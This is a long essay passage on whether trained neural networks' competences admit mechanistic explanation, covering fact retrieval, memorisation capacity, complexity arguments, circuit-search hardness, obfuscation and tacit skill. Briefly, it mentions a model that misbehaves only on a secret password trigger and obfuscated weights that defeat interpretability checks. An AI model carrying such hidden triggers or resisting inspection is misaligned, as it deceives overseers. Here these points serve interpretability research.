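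Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the layers a model needs to recall a single fact. One prompt asks for Angela Merkel's mother tongue. They passed the representation of Merkel's name through only some of the layers, and in the skipped layers they substituted activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates, for which the answer is "English". If the model still answered "German", it did not need the skipped layers.

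Hochman and colleagues tested 2,000 facts in each of two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Most facts needed several layers, which were often not adjacent. In 80.1% of cases for LLaMA and 82.7% for Qwen, a second set of layers could produce the answer. These backup routes were longer and ran through deeper layers. The researchers could not tell whether the models use these routes in normal operation or the routes are leftovers from training. They also warn that their search probably missed other routes.

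These results make it unlikely that the model stores each fact in one place. They may also explain why researchers can often change a fact by altering a layer that does not seem to store it. Hochman and colleagues suggest that such edits work because they disrupt a necessary step in retrieval. If so, a successful edit is poor evidence of where the model stores a fact.

### How much a model can memorise

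Researchers can measure how much a model has memorised without knowing how it does so. The idea is to see how much the model helps to compress its training data:

bits memorised = bits needed to write the data without the model − bits needed with it

Suppose a string has 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token takes 11 bits to encode, so the string takes 704 bits. If a trained model's predictions compress the string to 100 bits, the model has memorised 604 bits of it.

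Memorisation is hard to measure on ordinary text, because a model may predict a passage without having memorised it. For example, a model that can do arithmetic can complete a sentence giving the value of 2¹⁰⁰ without having seen that value. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, avoided this problem by training models on random strings, which have no pattern to learn. They increased the amount of data until a model couldn't memorise any more.

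GPT-style models memorised at most about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight with 32 bits of precision instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision was not used for memorising. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised until they ran out of capacity. When the data exceeded that capacity, they memorised less about individual passages and began to learn general patterns.

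Other experiments have produced figures different from 3.6. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per weight, based on invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only about 0.78 bits per weight when its transformers memorised random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) studied small sets of extra weights that developers add to a finished model and train separately. On one Qwen model, these stored about 2 bits per added weight, but the paper treats this as a lower bound because they might have stored more with longer training. Capacity evidently depends on the kind of data, the model and the training, so the 3.6 figure does not hold in general.

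Even the highest of these figures shows that large language models can't be mainly lookup tables of their training text. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights whose training text took up about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per weight, the model could memorise about 3.6 gigabytes. That is roughly one two-thousandth of the size of the training text, and text can't be compressed nearly that much.

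Models still have plenty of room for facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion weights to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, if it saw each fact 100 times. The paper itself estimates how many weights a closed model has from how many obscure facts it can recall. None of these measurements shows what share of a working model's weights stores facts, because a limit on random data doesn't show what a model has learned from real text.

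### Is a lookup table an explanation?

A lookup table can explain why a model gives a particular answer. If the model has memorised that "Obama" follows "Barack", the table entry and the training texts behind it explain why it gives this surname, and there is no deeper reason to find inside the model. In such cases, a table also counts as an explanation under surprise accounting.

But a table of inputs and outputs only describes what the model does, not how it finds the answer. The numbers in a phone book are arbitrary, but alphabetical order explains how people find the one they want. A network that memorises facts must also have some way of getting from a name to the right fact.

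Google DeepMind's argument is a convincing warning that the intermediate values may not match familiar concepts, but it does not show that memorisation has no mechanism. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) developed a method for building layers that store a given set of facts, with no retraining. Anyone who follows the method knows how the finished layers store and retrieve those facts, even if the facts are random. So we can fully explain how a network looks things up even if it uses no general concepts along the way.

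Trained networks may use a different method, just as trained adders need not work like hand-coded ones. Dugan and colleagues say it is still unclear how language models store facts. The Google DeepMind team did not rule out other kinds of structure. For example, each neuron might provide weak evidence about an athlete's sport, and the sum across many neurons might give the right answer. There were too many such hypotheses for the team to test, and whenever they refuted one, a similar one could take its place. This suggests that the mechanism is hard to find, but gives little reason to think it doesn't exist.

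It would also be a mistake to accept a lookup table as an explanation just because it matches a model's answers. The modular addition network that Nanda and colleagues studied got sums right that it had never seen in training, so it could not have been using a memorised list, even though a list of every sum would match its answers.

New inputs are therefore a fairly good test of which regularities need no further explanation. If a network does no better than base rates on entries that were missing from its training data, it has probably memorised the entries it was trained on, and we can accept that table without explaining it further. If it does better, some of its success must come from a rule or a shared clue, which still needs explaining. Many real abilities will combine memorised entries with rules or shared clues, as forming plurals does.

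Recalling a fact in response to a newly worded question is a competence by this test, although the fact itself is just a table entry. Good behaviour is also a competence. A model that behaves well on requests unlike any in its training cannot be looking up its responses in a table, so something in its computation must account for them.

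## Arguments from incompressibility and computational cost

An explanation of why a network succeeds on new inputs could be too long to be useful, or take too much work to find. People who expect this can draw on four arguments from the theory of computation, about incompressible functions, unpredictable processes, the computation needed to search for circuits, and deliberately scrambled programs.

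### Incompressible functions

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Switching programming languages changes K by at most a fixed amount, because a program in one language can run in another with a translator added. No general method can calculate K, but the length of any program that computes the function is an upper limit.

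Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses K to argue that simple explanations of complex AI systems have to be inaccurate:

1. An explanation of a network is a simpler function that approximates the one the network computes.
2. Any function with a lower K than the network's function must differ from it on at least one input.
3. Therefore, no explanation that is simpler than the network's function is completely accurate.

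Rao calls the second step the complexity gap theorem. In the proof, f is the network's function and g is the explanation, with K(g) smaller than K(f). If g and f gave the same output for every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f. But that program is shorter than the shortest program for f, which is a contradiction.

The proof is correct, but the theorem does little more than restate the definition of K. Suppose a network that adds modulo 113 gets five of the 12,769 possible sums wrong. A program that matches it exactly needs the rule for modular addition plus a list of the five exceptions. Each exception takes about 20 bits to record, so leaving out the list makes the program about 100 bits shorter. The program would then mispredict the network's output on five sums, which wouldn't matter for most purposes.

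This example also shows that K can be low even if the network is large. The rule for modular addition fits on one line, however many weights the network uses to carry it out.

Most functions have no description much shorter than a table of their outputs. For example, there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, ways to assign a yes or no to each of the 32 five-bit strings, but only about 4.2 million programs of up to 21 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of these functions has a program that short. But no network could be competent at computing such an incompressible function, because it couldn't use the outputs it saw in training to predict the others.

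Rao also argues that explanations of smooth functions get exponentially longer as the number of inputs grows. One can approximate any smooth function by dividing its inputs into a grid and listing one value for each cell. With 1,000 inputs and ten divisions for each, the grid has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ cells. But such a list is a very crude explanation, and many smooth functions have much shorter ones. For example, a function that copies its first input and ignores the other 999 takes one line to explain.

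How much error to tolerate depends on what the explanation is for, and sometimes a single input matters a great deal. If a model misbehaves only when it sees a secret password, an explanation that omits the password is right about almost every input but useless for a safety check. Adding the password would make the explanation only slightly longer, but finding it would be hard.

Rao concludes that no regulation can achieve unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible error all at once. The complexity gap theorem alone does not establish this, because it rules out only explanations with zero error.

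### What compression has to do with explanation

The argument also assumes that K measures how hard a function is to understand. Many people have linked understanding with compression. In *On the intelligibility of the universe* (2002), Chaitin argues that "comprehension is compression" and treats a scientific theory as a program for calculating observations. According to *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld holds that people who understand a subject better can produce more information about it from less memorised information. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) recounts that language models have made the idea more popular among computer scientists, because a model that predicts text well can also compress it.

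AlphaZero shows that a short description of a network can fail to explain how it works. As Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center points out, a short program containing the rules of its games and the learning algorithm, plus a random seed, determines all its weights. AlphaZero's Kolmogorov complexity is therefore low, and by Rao's measure the training program is a simple explanation with no error. Yet the program only describes how AlphaZero was produced, and someone who had read every line of it would still not know how the trained network recognises a strong position.

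Language models are less compressible in this way because the training recipe includes their training text, which can be far larger than their weights. In that case, the weights themselves are the shorter description of the model.

AlphaZero's training program is short only because it leaves an enormous amount of computation for later. Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity accounts for this by counting only programs that finish within a given number of steps. If the limit is the time AlphaZero takes to choose a move, the training program no longer qualifies, because it would have to repeat all of training first. Winer suggests that a good description of AlphaZero's structure might be a series of programs, from the short, slow one to increasingly long and fast ones. He admits these ideas are still half-baked.

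*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) develops a related measure of how much structure an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. By this measure, computation can create information. AlphaZero seems to be an example. Someone with unlimited computing power could work out the best move in any chess position from the rules, so they would learn nothing new about chess from the trained network. For an observer with limited computing power, the network contains a great deal that they could not work out from the rules.

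Chaitin deliberately ignores running time. He argues that the laws of physics can be simple even if deducing their consequences takes a long time, and that the complexity of ideas matters more than the time needed to apply them. This is reasonable if the aim is to find the basic laws. But people already know the basic laws of a neural network, which are the arithmetic of the forward pass and the training procedure, and want to understand their consequences.

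An object can also be incompressible and still easy to explain. A long random string has a K about equal to its length, but as Winer notes, "it's random" covers everything important about it. Sophistication, a measure designed for such cases, counts a string's structure and leaves out its random details. It is roughly the length of the shortest program that picks out a set in which the string is a typical member. A network with a high K might similarly have a short description of its structure, with the rest of its K coming from chance details of its training run.

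Compression therefore matters to explanation, but K is the wrong measure of it. A good explanation should be much shorter than a list of the network's outputs and should let people answer questions about the network without a huge amount of extra computation.

### Computational irreducibility

In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can predict its outcome with much less computation than running it takes. His main examples are cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule.

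Suppose a cell turns black whenever it or one of its neighbours was black in the previous step. If we start with one black cell, there will be 2n + 1 after n steps. This rule is reducible because we can work out the millionth row without computing the ones before it.

Under another rule, rule 30, a cell turns black if exactly one of two things was true in the previous step: its left neighbour was black, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour was black. With 1 for black and 0 for white, the first four rows are 1, 111, 11001 and 1101111. Later rows look more and more disordered. The rule and the starting row are a very short description of the whole pattern. Wolfram uses rule 30 to show that having such a description need not let us work out a particular row without computing the rows before it.

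In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram applies this idea to trained networks. His first premise is that training usually produces irreducible computations, which happen to give the right results. His second is that one can trace the steps of such a computation but cannot give a "global human-level explanation" of why it works.

Wolfram's evidence for the first premise comes from much simpler systems than neural networks. In one experiment, each position in a grid followed one of two rules, and he wanted a pattern to survive for exactly 50 steps. He changed the rule at one random position at a time and kept the change unless it made the result worse. This easily produced grids that worked, but most of them had no visible design. A much simpler solution used the second rule at only one position, but the random changes usually did not find it. Wolfram compares the result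 of training to a wall built from whatever stones were lying around, with no deeper reason for the pattern they form.

This shows that a search can find a messy solution when a tidy one exists. But the 50-step task has only one starting pattern, so it can't show how a system handles new inputs. Wolfram also trained grids to compute a simple function over a range of inputs, and again saw no clear mechanism. In both cases, his main evidence is that the pictures look complicated. The neuron layer in the modular addition network also looked like an arbitrary table until Yip and colleagues recognised it as numerical integration.

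The second premise is mistaken because predicting an output is different from explaining it. When we multiply two 50-digit numbers by hand, we can't know the middle digits of the answer without doing most of the calculation. But we understand every step of the method and can prove that it always gives the right answer. To explain a competence, we have to explain why a network's answers are usually right, which may not require a shortcut to any particular answer.

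The same confusion affects *The limited upside of interpretability*, which argues that the most efficient way to predict a complex AI agent is usually to run it in its actual environment. One reader replied that anyone who knows roughly how AlphaZero works can predict that it will win, even though nobody can predict its moves without running it. The essay draws on ecologists who think that ecosystems are irreducible, but in a passage it quotes, they acknowledge that people can often explain an ecosystem's behaviour in hindsight. The essay also accepts that a detailed understanding of large models may be possible in theory, so its objection is really to the amount of time and computation this would take.

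Averages can be predictable even when individual cases are not. The temperature and pressure of a gas follow simple laws, although nobody can track its molecules. Similarly, ARC's method estimates the average output of wide random networks without running them on any input.

Wolfram could still object that there is nothing to know about rule 30 beyond the rule itself, and that a trained network may likewise have no organisation above its arithmetic. Such a network would have no mechanistic explanation, but the reason would be its lack of organisation, not its irreducibility. Long multiplication, for example, has no easy shortcut but is highly organised. Wolfram also holds that every irreducible system contains "pockets" of reducibility, where simpler descriptions work, though he thinks it is unclear whether those in trained networks will concern anything people care about. The circles in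 modular addition networks and the last-digit features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are encouraging examples, since they account for much of how these networks get their answers.

Wolfram also predicts that forcing machine learning to be understandable would remove much of its power. OpenAI's sparse models give this some support, because they need far more computation to match normal ones. But better methods might reduce the extra computation needed for understandable circuits.

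### The cost of searching for circuits

Someone looking for a small circuit in a network has a huge number of candidates. A network with 16 neurons has 65,536 possible sets of neurons, which a computer can try in moments, but one with 512 neurons has about 10¹⁵⁴ possible sets.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied whether any method could find circuits much faster than trying every possible one. Their central problem is to find a set of neurons, within a given size limit, that gives the same output as the full network on a given input after the rest of the network is removed. This problem is NP-complete, which means that checking a proposed circuit is easy but finding one is as hard as any problem in NP. Unless P equals NP, which few theorists believe, no efficient method can solve it for every network.

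The problem is even harder if the circuit must match the network on every possible input, because then even checking a proposed circuit may take too long. This version of the problem belongs to the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ, which covers questions of the form "is there a circuit such that, for every input, the outputs match?"

The table shows how hard several versions of the search are.

| What to find | For given inputs | For all possible inputs |
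|---|---|---|
| A small set of neurons that gives the right output alone | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| A small set whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | At least as hard |
| A small set that produces another input's output when given its activations | NP-complete | At least as hard |
| A set of any size that works alone, plus one neuron it cannot do without | Efficient | Unknown |
| Neurons that respond strongly to one group of inputs but not to another | Efficient | Unknown |

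The hard searches remain hard when the network has only a few layers. No efficient method is guaranteed to find even a circuit that is nearly as small as possible.

Finding a working set and one neuron essential to it is much easier. One can remove neurons from the full network one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. The remaining set works and fails without that neuron, but may still contain hundreds of neurons that do nothing. Adolfi and colleagues think that a well-known automatic method, which removes a component whenever doing so has little effect on behaviour, succeeds because it solves this easier problem. That would also explain why such methods often find circuits that have unnecessary parts or fail on other inputs.

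*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents another fast method, whose compute grows roughly with the square of the number of places in the model that it examines. This is consistent with the hardness results, because a fast method can find useful circuits without always finding the smallest ones.

One could argue from these results that fully explaining a competence is intractable, because it requires finding the competence's smallest circuit, and finding that circuit is intractable. The results do not suggest that no explanation exists, since every network that gives an output has a smallest circuit that gives the same output.

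The first premise is doubtful. The smallest circuit that works alone may not be the one the network uses, or may be only part of that circuit. The XOR experiments left this possibility open. Nanda and colleagues explained most of a modular addition network by finding a pattern in its weights, without looking for the smallest set of neurons that could do the task. The hardness of one search method therefore doesn't show that explanation is hard in general.

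The second premise holds only in the worst case. A problem can be NP-complete even if it is hard only for some networks, such as those a theorist could construct to encode a difficult puzzle. It may be much easier for the networks that training produces. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a parallel from the history of neural networks. In 1992, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest published a proof that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with just two hidden neurons and one output neuron can fit a given set of examples. Companies can still train networks with billions of weights because training doesn't have to solve every possible case or find a perfect fit.

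Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but think the evidence so far is against it. They cite experiments in which existing methods gave inconsistent results or found circuits that did not match the network's behaviour. A hard search would produce such failures, but weak methods or a poor choice of parts would also produce them. Training may affect how hard the search is, since OpenAI's sparse models had much smaller circuits than normal models with the same loss.

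The researchers do not think their results should stop people from trying. They point out that the NP-complete searches can be translated into satisfiability problems, which ask whether some combination of yes-or-no values meets a list of conditions. Satisfiability is also NP-complete, but programs for solving it often work well in practice. Researchers can try these programs on real networks, although nobody can be sure in advance that they will work on large ones.

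### Obfuscation

Someone could also deliberately make a network hard to explain. Winer notes that most cryptographers believe indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way of rewriting a program so that it still does the same thing, but a reader limited to polynomial-time computation can learn nothing from the code beyond the program's inputs and outputs.

Winer's description is informal, and the technical guarantee is a little weaker. If two programs have the same length and always give the same outputs, no efficient reader can tell which of them an obfuscated program came from. Suppose two chess programs of the same length always choose the same moves, one by searching ahead and the other by applying a long list of rules. After obfuscation, an efficient reader could not tell which method the programmer had used.

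If someone could obfuscate a network's weights in this way, analysing the finished weights would be hopeless, but the programmer could still explain them by revealing the original code and the random choices used to scramble it. Anyone could then repeat the process and check that it produced the same weights. Obfuscation is therefore a particularly clear case where an explanation exists, and may be short and easy to follow, but is practically impossible to find from the weights alone.

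It is much less clear whether this affects ordinary networks. Obfuscation is deliberate, and its existence does not suggest that training does the same thing by accident. But its existence does show that no efficient method can recover the mechanism from the weights of every possible network. This matters for safety because a method that works on ordinary networks might fail on one designed to resist it.

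ARC's plan to record structure during training is meant to avoid this problem, and its *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* gives a reason to hope that the plan would not require too much computation. Suppose a training procedure tries small random changes to a network and keeps those that improve it. If each improvement requires only an equally small change to the explanation, then finding the change to the explanation should take no longer than finding the improvement.

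One problem is that an explanation can be longer than the thing it explains. ARC's example is the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. Its rules take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but explaining a regularity on the grid might require describing a recurring 250-cell pattern that causes it.

ARC replies that such a pattern can cause a regularity only if it appears often enough. For instance, small patterns called gliders often form from random cells, then travel across the grid and can link events in different places. A search for patterns that uses as much computation as running the game on random cells should therefore find gliders too. In this case the explanation is longer than the rules, but finding it takes no more computation than running the game.

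This argument is promising, but ARC acknowledges that its central claim, that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding and running the model, is a conjecture. In a 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Christiano wrote that for a network with a trillion weights, he hopes for a single explanation with roughly a trillion parameters that would help answer typical questions about the network. Very specific questions might need a little extra advice.

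Winer sees a connection between this plan and the series of programs that might describe AlphaZero. The short training program leaves out the computation that produced the network, but a record of training would preserve some of the results of that computation, so nobody would have to repeat it. ARC does not yet fully understand the connection.

Recording structure during training would not help with every network. If someone wrote an obfuscated program directly into the weights, there would be no gradual process to record. People who download open models usually have only the finished weights, so they would have to rely on the developer for the record or find the structure without it.

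## Arguments from skill, distributed representation and emergence

Some philosophers and AI researchers doubt that every competence has parts and steps that someone could describe, even in an explanation that is very long or very hard to find. The oldest reason for this doubt is human skill, since people can do many things without being able to say how.

### Knowing how

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, attacked the idea that acting intelligently means considering a rule or fact and then acting on it. He imagined a good chess player who tells a poor one every rule and tactical tip he can think of. The poor player memorises them all but may still play badly, because he doesn't notice when a tip applies or can't work out how to apply it.

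More tips wouldn't solve the problem. People can choose and apply a rule intelligently or stupidly. If every intelligent act required considering a rule first, applying that rule well would require considering another rule, and nobody could ever start. Ryle also borrowed an example from Lewis Carroll, in which a pupil understands the premises and the conclusion of an argument but can't see that the conclusion follows. His teacher adds the premise that if the other premises are true, so is the conclusion. The pupil accepts it but still can't see the connection, so the teacher adds another premise, and so on forever. No number of extra premises will give the pupil the ability to draw the inference.

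Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, called such knowledge tacit and held that "we know more than we can tell". One of his examples, in *Personal Knowledge* (1958), was cycling. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and for a given lean, the sharpness of the turn should be inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so at twice the speed the turn need be only a quarter as sharp. Few cyclists know this rule, and learning it wouldn't keep a beginner upright.

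The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of early AI, argued that experts respond directly to a situation, without needing deliberate judgement. According to *Troubles with anti-intellectualism*, one of his favourite examples was lightning chess, where players have no time to analyse the position. An expert can give reasons for a move afterwards, but Dreyfus saw no grounds for thinking those reasons had guided it.

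### The intellectualist reply

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson (2001) defended a version of the view that Ryle attacked, arguing that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowledge of facts. For example, to know how to ride a bicycle is to know of some way of riding that it is a way for you to ride.

Ryle's regress argument depends on the assumption that people know how to do whatever they do. Noë's *Against intellectualism* (2005) recounts two counterexamples from Stanley and Williamson. Hannah digests her food without knowing how to digest, and she can win a fair lottery without knowing how to win one. The assumption is plausible only for intentional actions, but people often bring a fact to mind without intending to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives the example of a driver who brakes at a red light. If the driver doesn't have to consider the colour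 of the light intentionally, no further knowledge is necessary and the regress stops. Noë objected that digestion is not something a person does at all, and that someone could consider a fact unconsciously but still intentionally.

Intellectualists also have to explain why people often know the facts about how to do something but still can't do it. Suppose a swimming instructor points at a swimmer and tells a beginner, truthfully, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner now knows a fact about how to swim but may still be unable to swim. Stanley and Williamson answer that someone who knows how to swim knows this fact in a special, practical way. Critics object that this practical way of knowing is just knowing how under another name.

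The philosopher Carlotta Pavese has tried to make the idea more precise by comparing it to a computer program, which breaks a task into operations that the machine can already carry out. This comparison also suggests how the regress could end. A computer doesn't need further rules for following its basic instructions, because its circuits carry them out. Ryle was right that consulting rules can't explain all intelligent action, but a mechanism could explain the rest.

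Ryle was mainly asking what it means to call an action intelligent, not what produces it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Gilbert Ryle*, Jerry Fodor, who explained thinking in terms of mental representations, admitted that he would be "in trouble" if it were a mistake to answer such questions with mechanisms. But if Ryle's questions are only about concepts, his answers cannot show that skills have no mechanism.

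### What the expert cannot say

Ryle, Polanyi and Dreyfus give good reasons to believe that an expert cannot state the rules behind a skill, but this doesn't imply that nobody can state a mechanism for that skill.

When ball players catch a ball, their eyes jump ahead of it one or more times during its flight. The players believe that they watch the ball the whole time, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, but researchers can describe what their eyes do. Similarly, Polanyi could state a rule that cyclists unknowingly follow, and researchers could trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds even though the model's output described a different method.

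Ryle himself accepted this. He wrote that it is "always possible in principle, if not in practice" to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed. People reasoned well long before Aristotle, and logicians later extracted formulas from their reasoning.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott do not distinguish the two claims in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They observe that drivers often can't say why they chose one parking space over the next, and they cite Polanyi's remark. They argue that if people struggle to explain their own thinking, it is ambitious to expect a step-by-step account of the reasoning of an AI model of similar complexity. But researchers can inspect and alter a model's individual neurons, which drivers can't do with their own while choosing a parking space. The drivers' failure to explain their choice is therefore only weak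 evidence about what researchers can achieve.

Human skill gives us reason to doubt one type of explanation, which consists of rules in the vocabulary people use for the task. AI researchers spent decades writing down such rules. By the late 1980s, many had concluded that the resulting systems were too brittle to match human experts and that nobody could write down common sense this way.

### Concepts as approximations

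Connectionism is an approach to psychology that models the mind with neural networks. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) suggested that novices follow rules they can put into words, but that practice gradually replaces these rules with connection strengths, much as training sets a network's weights.

Smolensky distinguished two levels for describing such a system. The conceptual level uses the concepts that people consciously apply to the task, such as "coffee" or "voltage". The subconceptual level consists of the numerical activity of individual units, each of which helps represent many concepts. He hypothesized that a description of intuitive skill can be complete, formal and precise all at once only at the subconceptual level. He compared conceptual descriptions to Newtonian mechanics, which works well for everyday objects even though quantum mechanics is more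 accurate.

One of his examples is a network's representation of coffee. We might try to isolate it by subtracting the pattern of activity for a cup without coffee from the pattern for a cup with coffee. This leaves features such as hot liquid, a burnt smell, and brown liquid touching porcelain. If we start with a can of coffee instead, we get a different pattern, with no porcelain features. The patterns overlap enough for the network to treat them similarly, but no single pattern is exactly "coffee".

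Smolensky also gave a mathematical reason why descriptions in terms of concepts might be only approximate. If each unit's output were just a weighted sum of its inputs, one could work out the effects of "cup" and "coffee" separately and add them, and a description in terms of concepts would be as exact as one in terms of units. But such networks can't do much, so useful ones include a nonlinear step. Suppose that a unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative, and that "cup" contributes 2 to this total and "coffee" contributes −3. Alone, "cup" produces an output of 2 and "coffee" produces 0, but together they produce 0, not 2. Adding up the effects of concepts will lead to errors like this, and later layers can magnify them.

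A network that Smolensky built with Mary Riley shows how good the approximation can be. It answers questions about a simple electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltages if a resistance increases. Some units represent whether each quantity rises, falls or stays the same. Others represent combinations of changes that the laws of physics allow, such as resistance and voltage rising while current stays the same. Each connection makes the units more likely to settle on an allowed combination but doesn't guarantee that they will.

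The network always answers a well-posed question correctly if it has unlimited time, as if Ohm's law were written inside it. When it is given contradictory information, it satisfies as many of the constraints as it can, even if that means breaking Ohm's law. So "it applies Ohm's law" perfectly describes what the network does under ideal conditions, but is wrong about how the network does it and fails to predict its behavior in other conditions.

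### The strongest case for a partly irreducible competence

Smolensky's hypothesis explains why a conceptual description should fall short without relying on what experts can report, and it allows that such a description can be useful and largely correct. Applied to a trained network, it suggests that part of a competence might be explained in recognisable steps, while the rest has no explanation beyond the arithmetic. The competence would then be partly irreducible, in that it has no exact explanation at the algorithmic level, the middle of Marr's three. This is easier to believe than the claim that a network has no structure at all, and it fits the experience of researchers whose explanations of language models always leave something unexplained.

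But Smolensky stated the hypothesis in two ways. One is that precise conceptual descriptions are generally intractable, meaning that they are hard to find and use. The other is that the system "does not admit" such a description, meaning that none exists. Because of the nonlinear step, simply adding concepts together fails, but an exact account could include their interactions. There might be a great many interactions, so this is a better argument that an exact explanation would be long than that none exists. Smolensky presented the hypothesis as a foundation for research and did not try to prove it.

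His own examples also suggest that a description below the level of everyday concepts can still be a mechanistic explanation. He and Riley chose the job of each unit in the circuit network, so each job can be stated. David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained another network to form the past tenses of English verbs, and it represented sounds with features such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". Hardly anyone thinks about verbs in these terms, but a linguist can understand them. A network's competence resists explanation in terms of parts and steps only if neither its units nor combinations of them have roles that can be stated at any level of detail.

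Evidence for separable features in trained networks counts against this possibility. Haiku has features for the last digits of sums, and altering them changes its answers in roughly the expected way. Descriptions of individual neurons in a Qwen model were good enough to repair most of the damage from silencing those neurons. Such features don't have to match ordinary concepts. In ARC's network for finding the second-largest number, one neuron roughly tracks how far the latest number falls below the largest so far, a quantity that has no common name but can be described exactly.

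Other findings are what Smolensky would have expected. Williams and colleagues note that, under the superposition hypothesis, features may be almost perpendicular directions in activation space. Such features interfere with one another. If two directions are 87° apart, a measurement along one picks up about 5% of the activity along the other. A description that treats the features as fully separate is then slightly wrong everywhere, and the errors can build up from layer to layer.

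When researchers enlarge a dictionary, its features split, which may also reflect the kind of context dependence in the coffee example. A small dictionary might have one feature for coffee, while a larger one might have separate features for coffee in cups and coffee in cans. The larger dictionary would describe the network more precisely but at greater length. If this usually happens, context makes explanations longer but not impossible.

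The evidence on features therefore makes the irreducible part smaller, but nobody knows whether it would eventually disappear. Researchers could test this by adding features and interactions and checking whether the errors of feature-based explanations keep shrinking or level off while still large enough to matter to the competence. If the errors leveled off in this way with several different kinds of features, Smolensky's stronger claim would be much more plausible.

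### Emergence

Hendrycks and Hiscott's main argument is that trying to understand AI from its neurons and circuits upwards is misguided because language models are complex systems. Like the atmosphere and the brain, a language model has a huge number of parts with countless weak, nonlinear connections between them. Such systems have emergent properties, which a smaller number of the same parts would lack. They point out that meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron.

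Whether this is a problem for mechanistic explanation depends on the kind of emergence. A property is weakly emergent if it follows from a system's parts and their arrangement but is hard to foresee from the parts alone. It is strongly emergent if no one could deduce it, even in principle, from complete knowledge of the parts and their interactions. Philosophers who believe in strong emergence often have consciousness in mind.

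A network's competences cannot be strongly emergent, because its weights and inputs determine every activation and output, and therefore how well it performs. Developers may be surprised when a larger model has an ability that smaller ones lacked, but their surprise doesn't make the ability strongly emergent.

Weak emergence is compatible with a mechanism. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) argues that because of emergence, lower-level descriptions give little information about a network's behaviour. It uses the example of a flock, in which each bird steers towards the average heading of its neighbours. Nobody could discover this rule by studying a single bird, but the rule still describes what each bird does, and simple simulated birds that follow a few such rules form realistic flocks. The flock therefore has a mechanistic explanation,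 which requires studying the parts together. Some philosophers call a property weakly emergent only if one has to simulate the system to discover it, but a process without shortcuts, such as long multiplication, can still have an explanation.

The comparison with the weather can also mislead. We can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure because its molecules are nearly interchangeable. Smolensky imagines asking a physicist where 20 particles will go in a system of 10,000 particles with 10,000 different masses and 500,000 different forces between them. The physicist would probably calculate some averages and suggest using a computer for anything more. A trained network resembles this system because its abilities depend on many particular weights and not on their average. In this respect it is closer to an organism, whose parts also differ because a long process of selection favoured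 arrangements that worked. Biologists have had great success in finding out what such parts do.

Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that models often keep their overall behaviour when researchers remove entire layers. They take this as a sign that the parts' organisation matters more than the parts themselves. It may also mean that models have backup routes, as they seem to have for recalling facts. If so, the individual parts still matter, and a good explanation of the model would include the backup routes.

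They also appeal to the field's track record. In 2021, researchers looked for the sentences that most strongly activated a single neuron in the language model BERT and found a convincing pattern, but it vanished when they used a different collection of sentences. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months identifying the parts of the 70-billion-weight model Chinchilla that perform one task, but these parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Such cases are good reasons to distrust explanations tested on only one kind of input. They don't show that BERT and Chinchilla have no mechanisms, and the AI Frontiers essay goes too far in calling the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent". By the time the essay appeared, Anthropic had already traced how Haiku adds, and the work on individual neurons has since strengthened the case for interpretability.

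### Mechanisms at higher levels

Meteorologists and biologists often explain things at a level far above molecules. On a sunny day at the coast, for example, the land warms faster than the sea. The air above the land rises, and cooler air flows in from the sea to replace it. This explanation of a sea breeze is mechanistic, even though it leaves out molecules, because it describes the parts, what each of them does and how their arrangement produces the wind.

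In reply to Hendrycks and Hiscott, Williams and colleagues point out that mechanisms contain smaller mechanisms. One neuroscientist may treat a neuron's firing as a single step in explaining a behaviour, while another explains the firing itself by the opening and closing of channels in the cell's membrane. Neither explanation is more mechanistic than the other. Interpretability researchers already work at several levels. For example, the circles in modular addition networks and the parallel paths in Haiku each involve many neurons.

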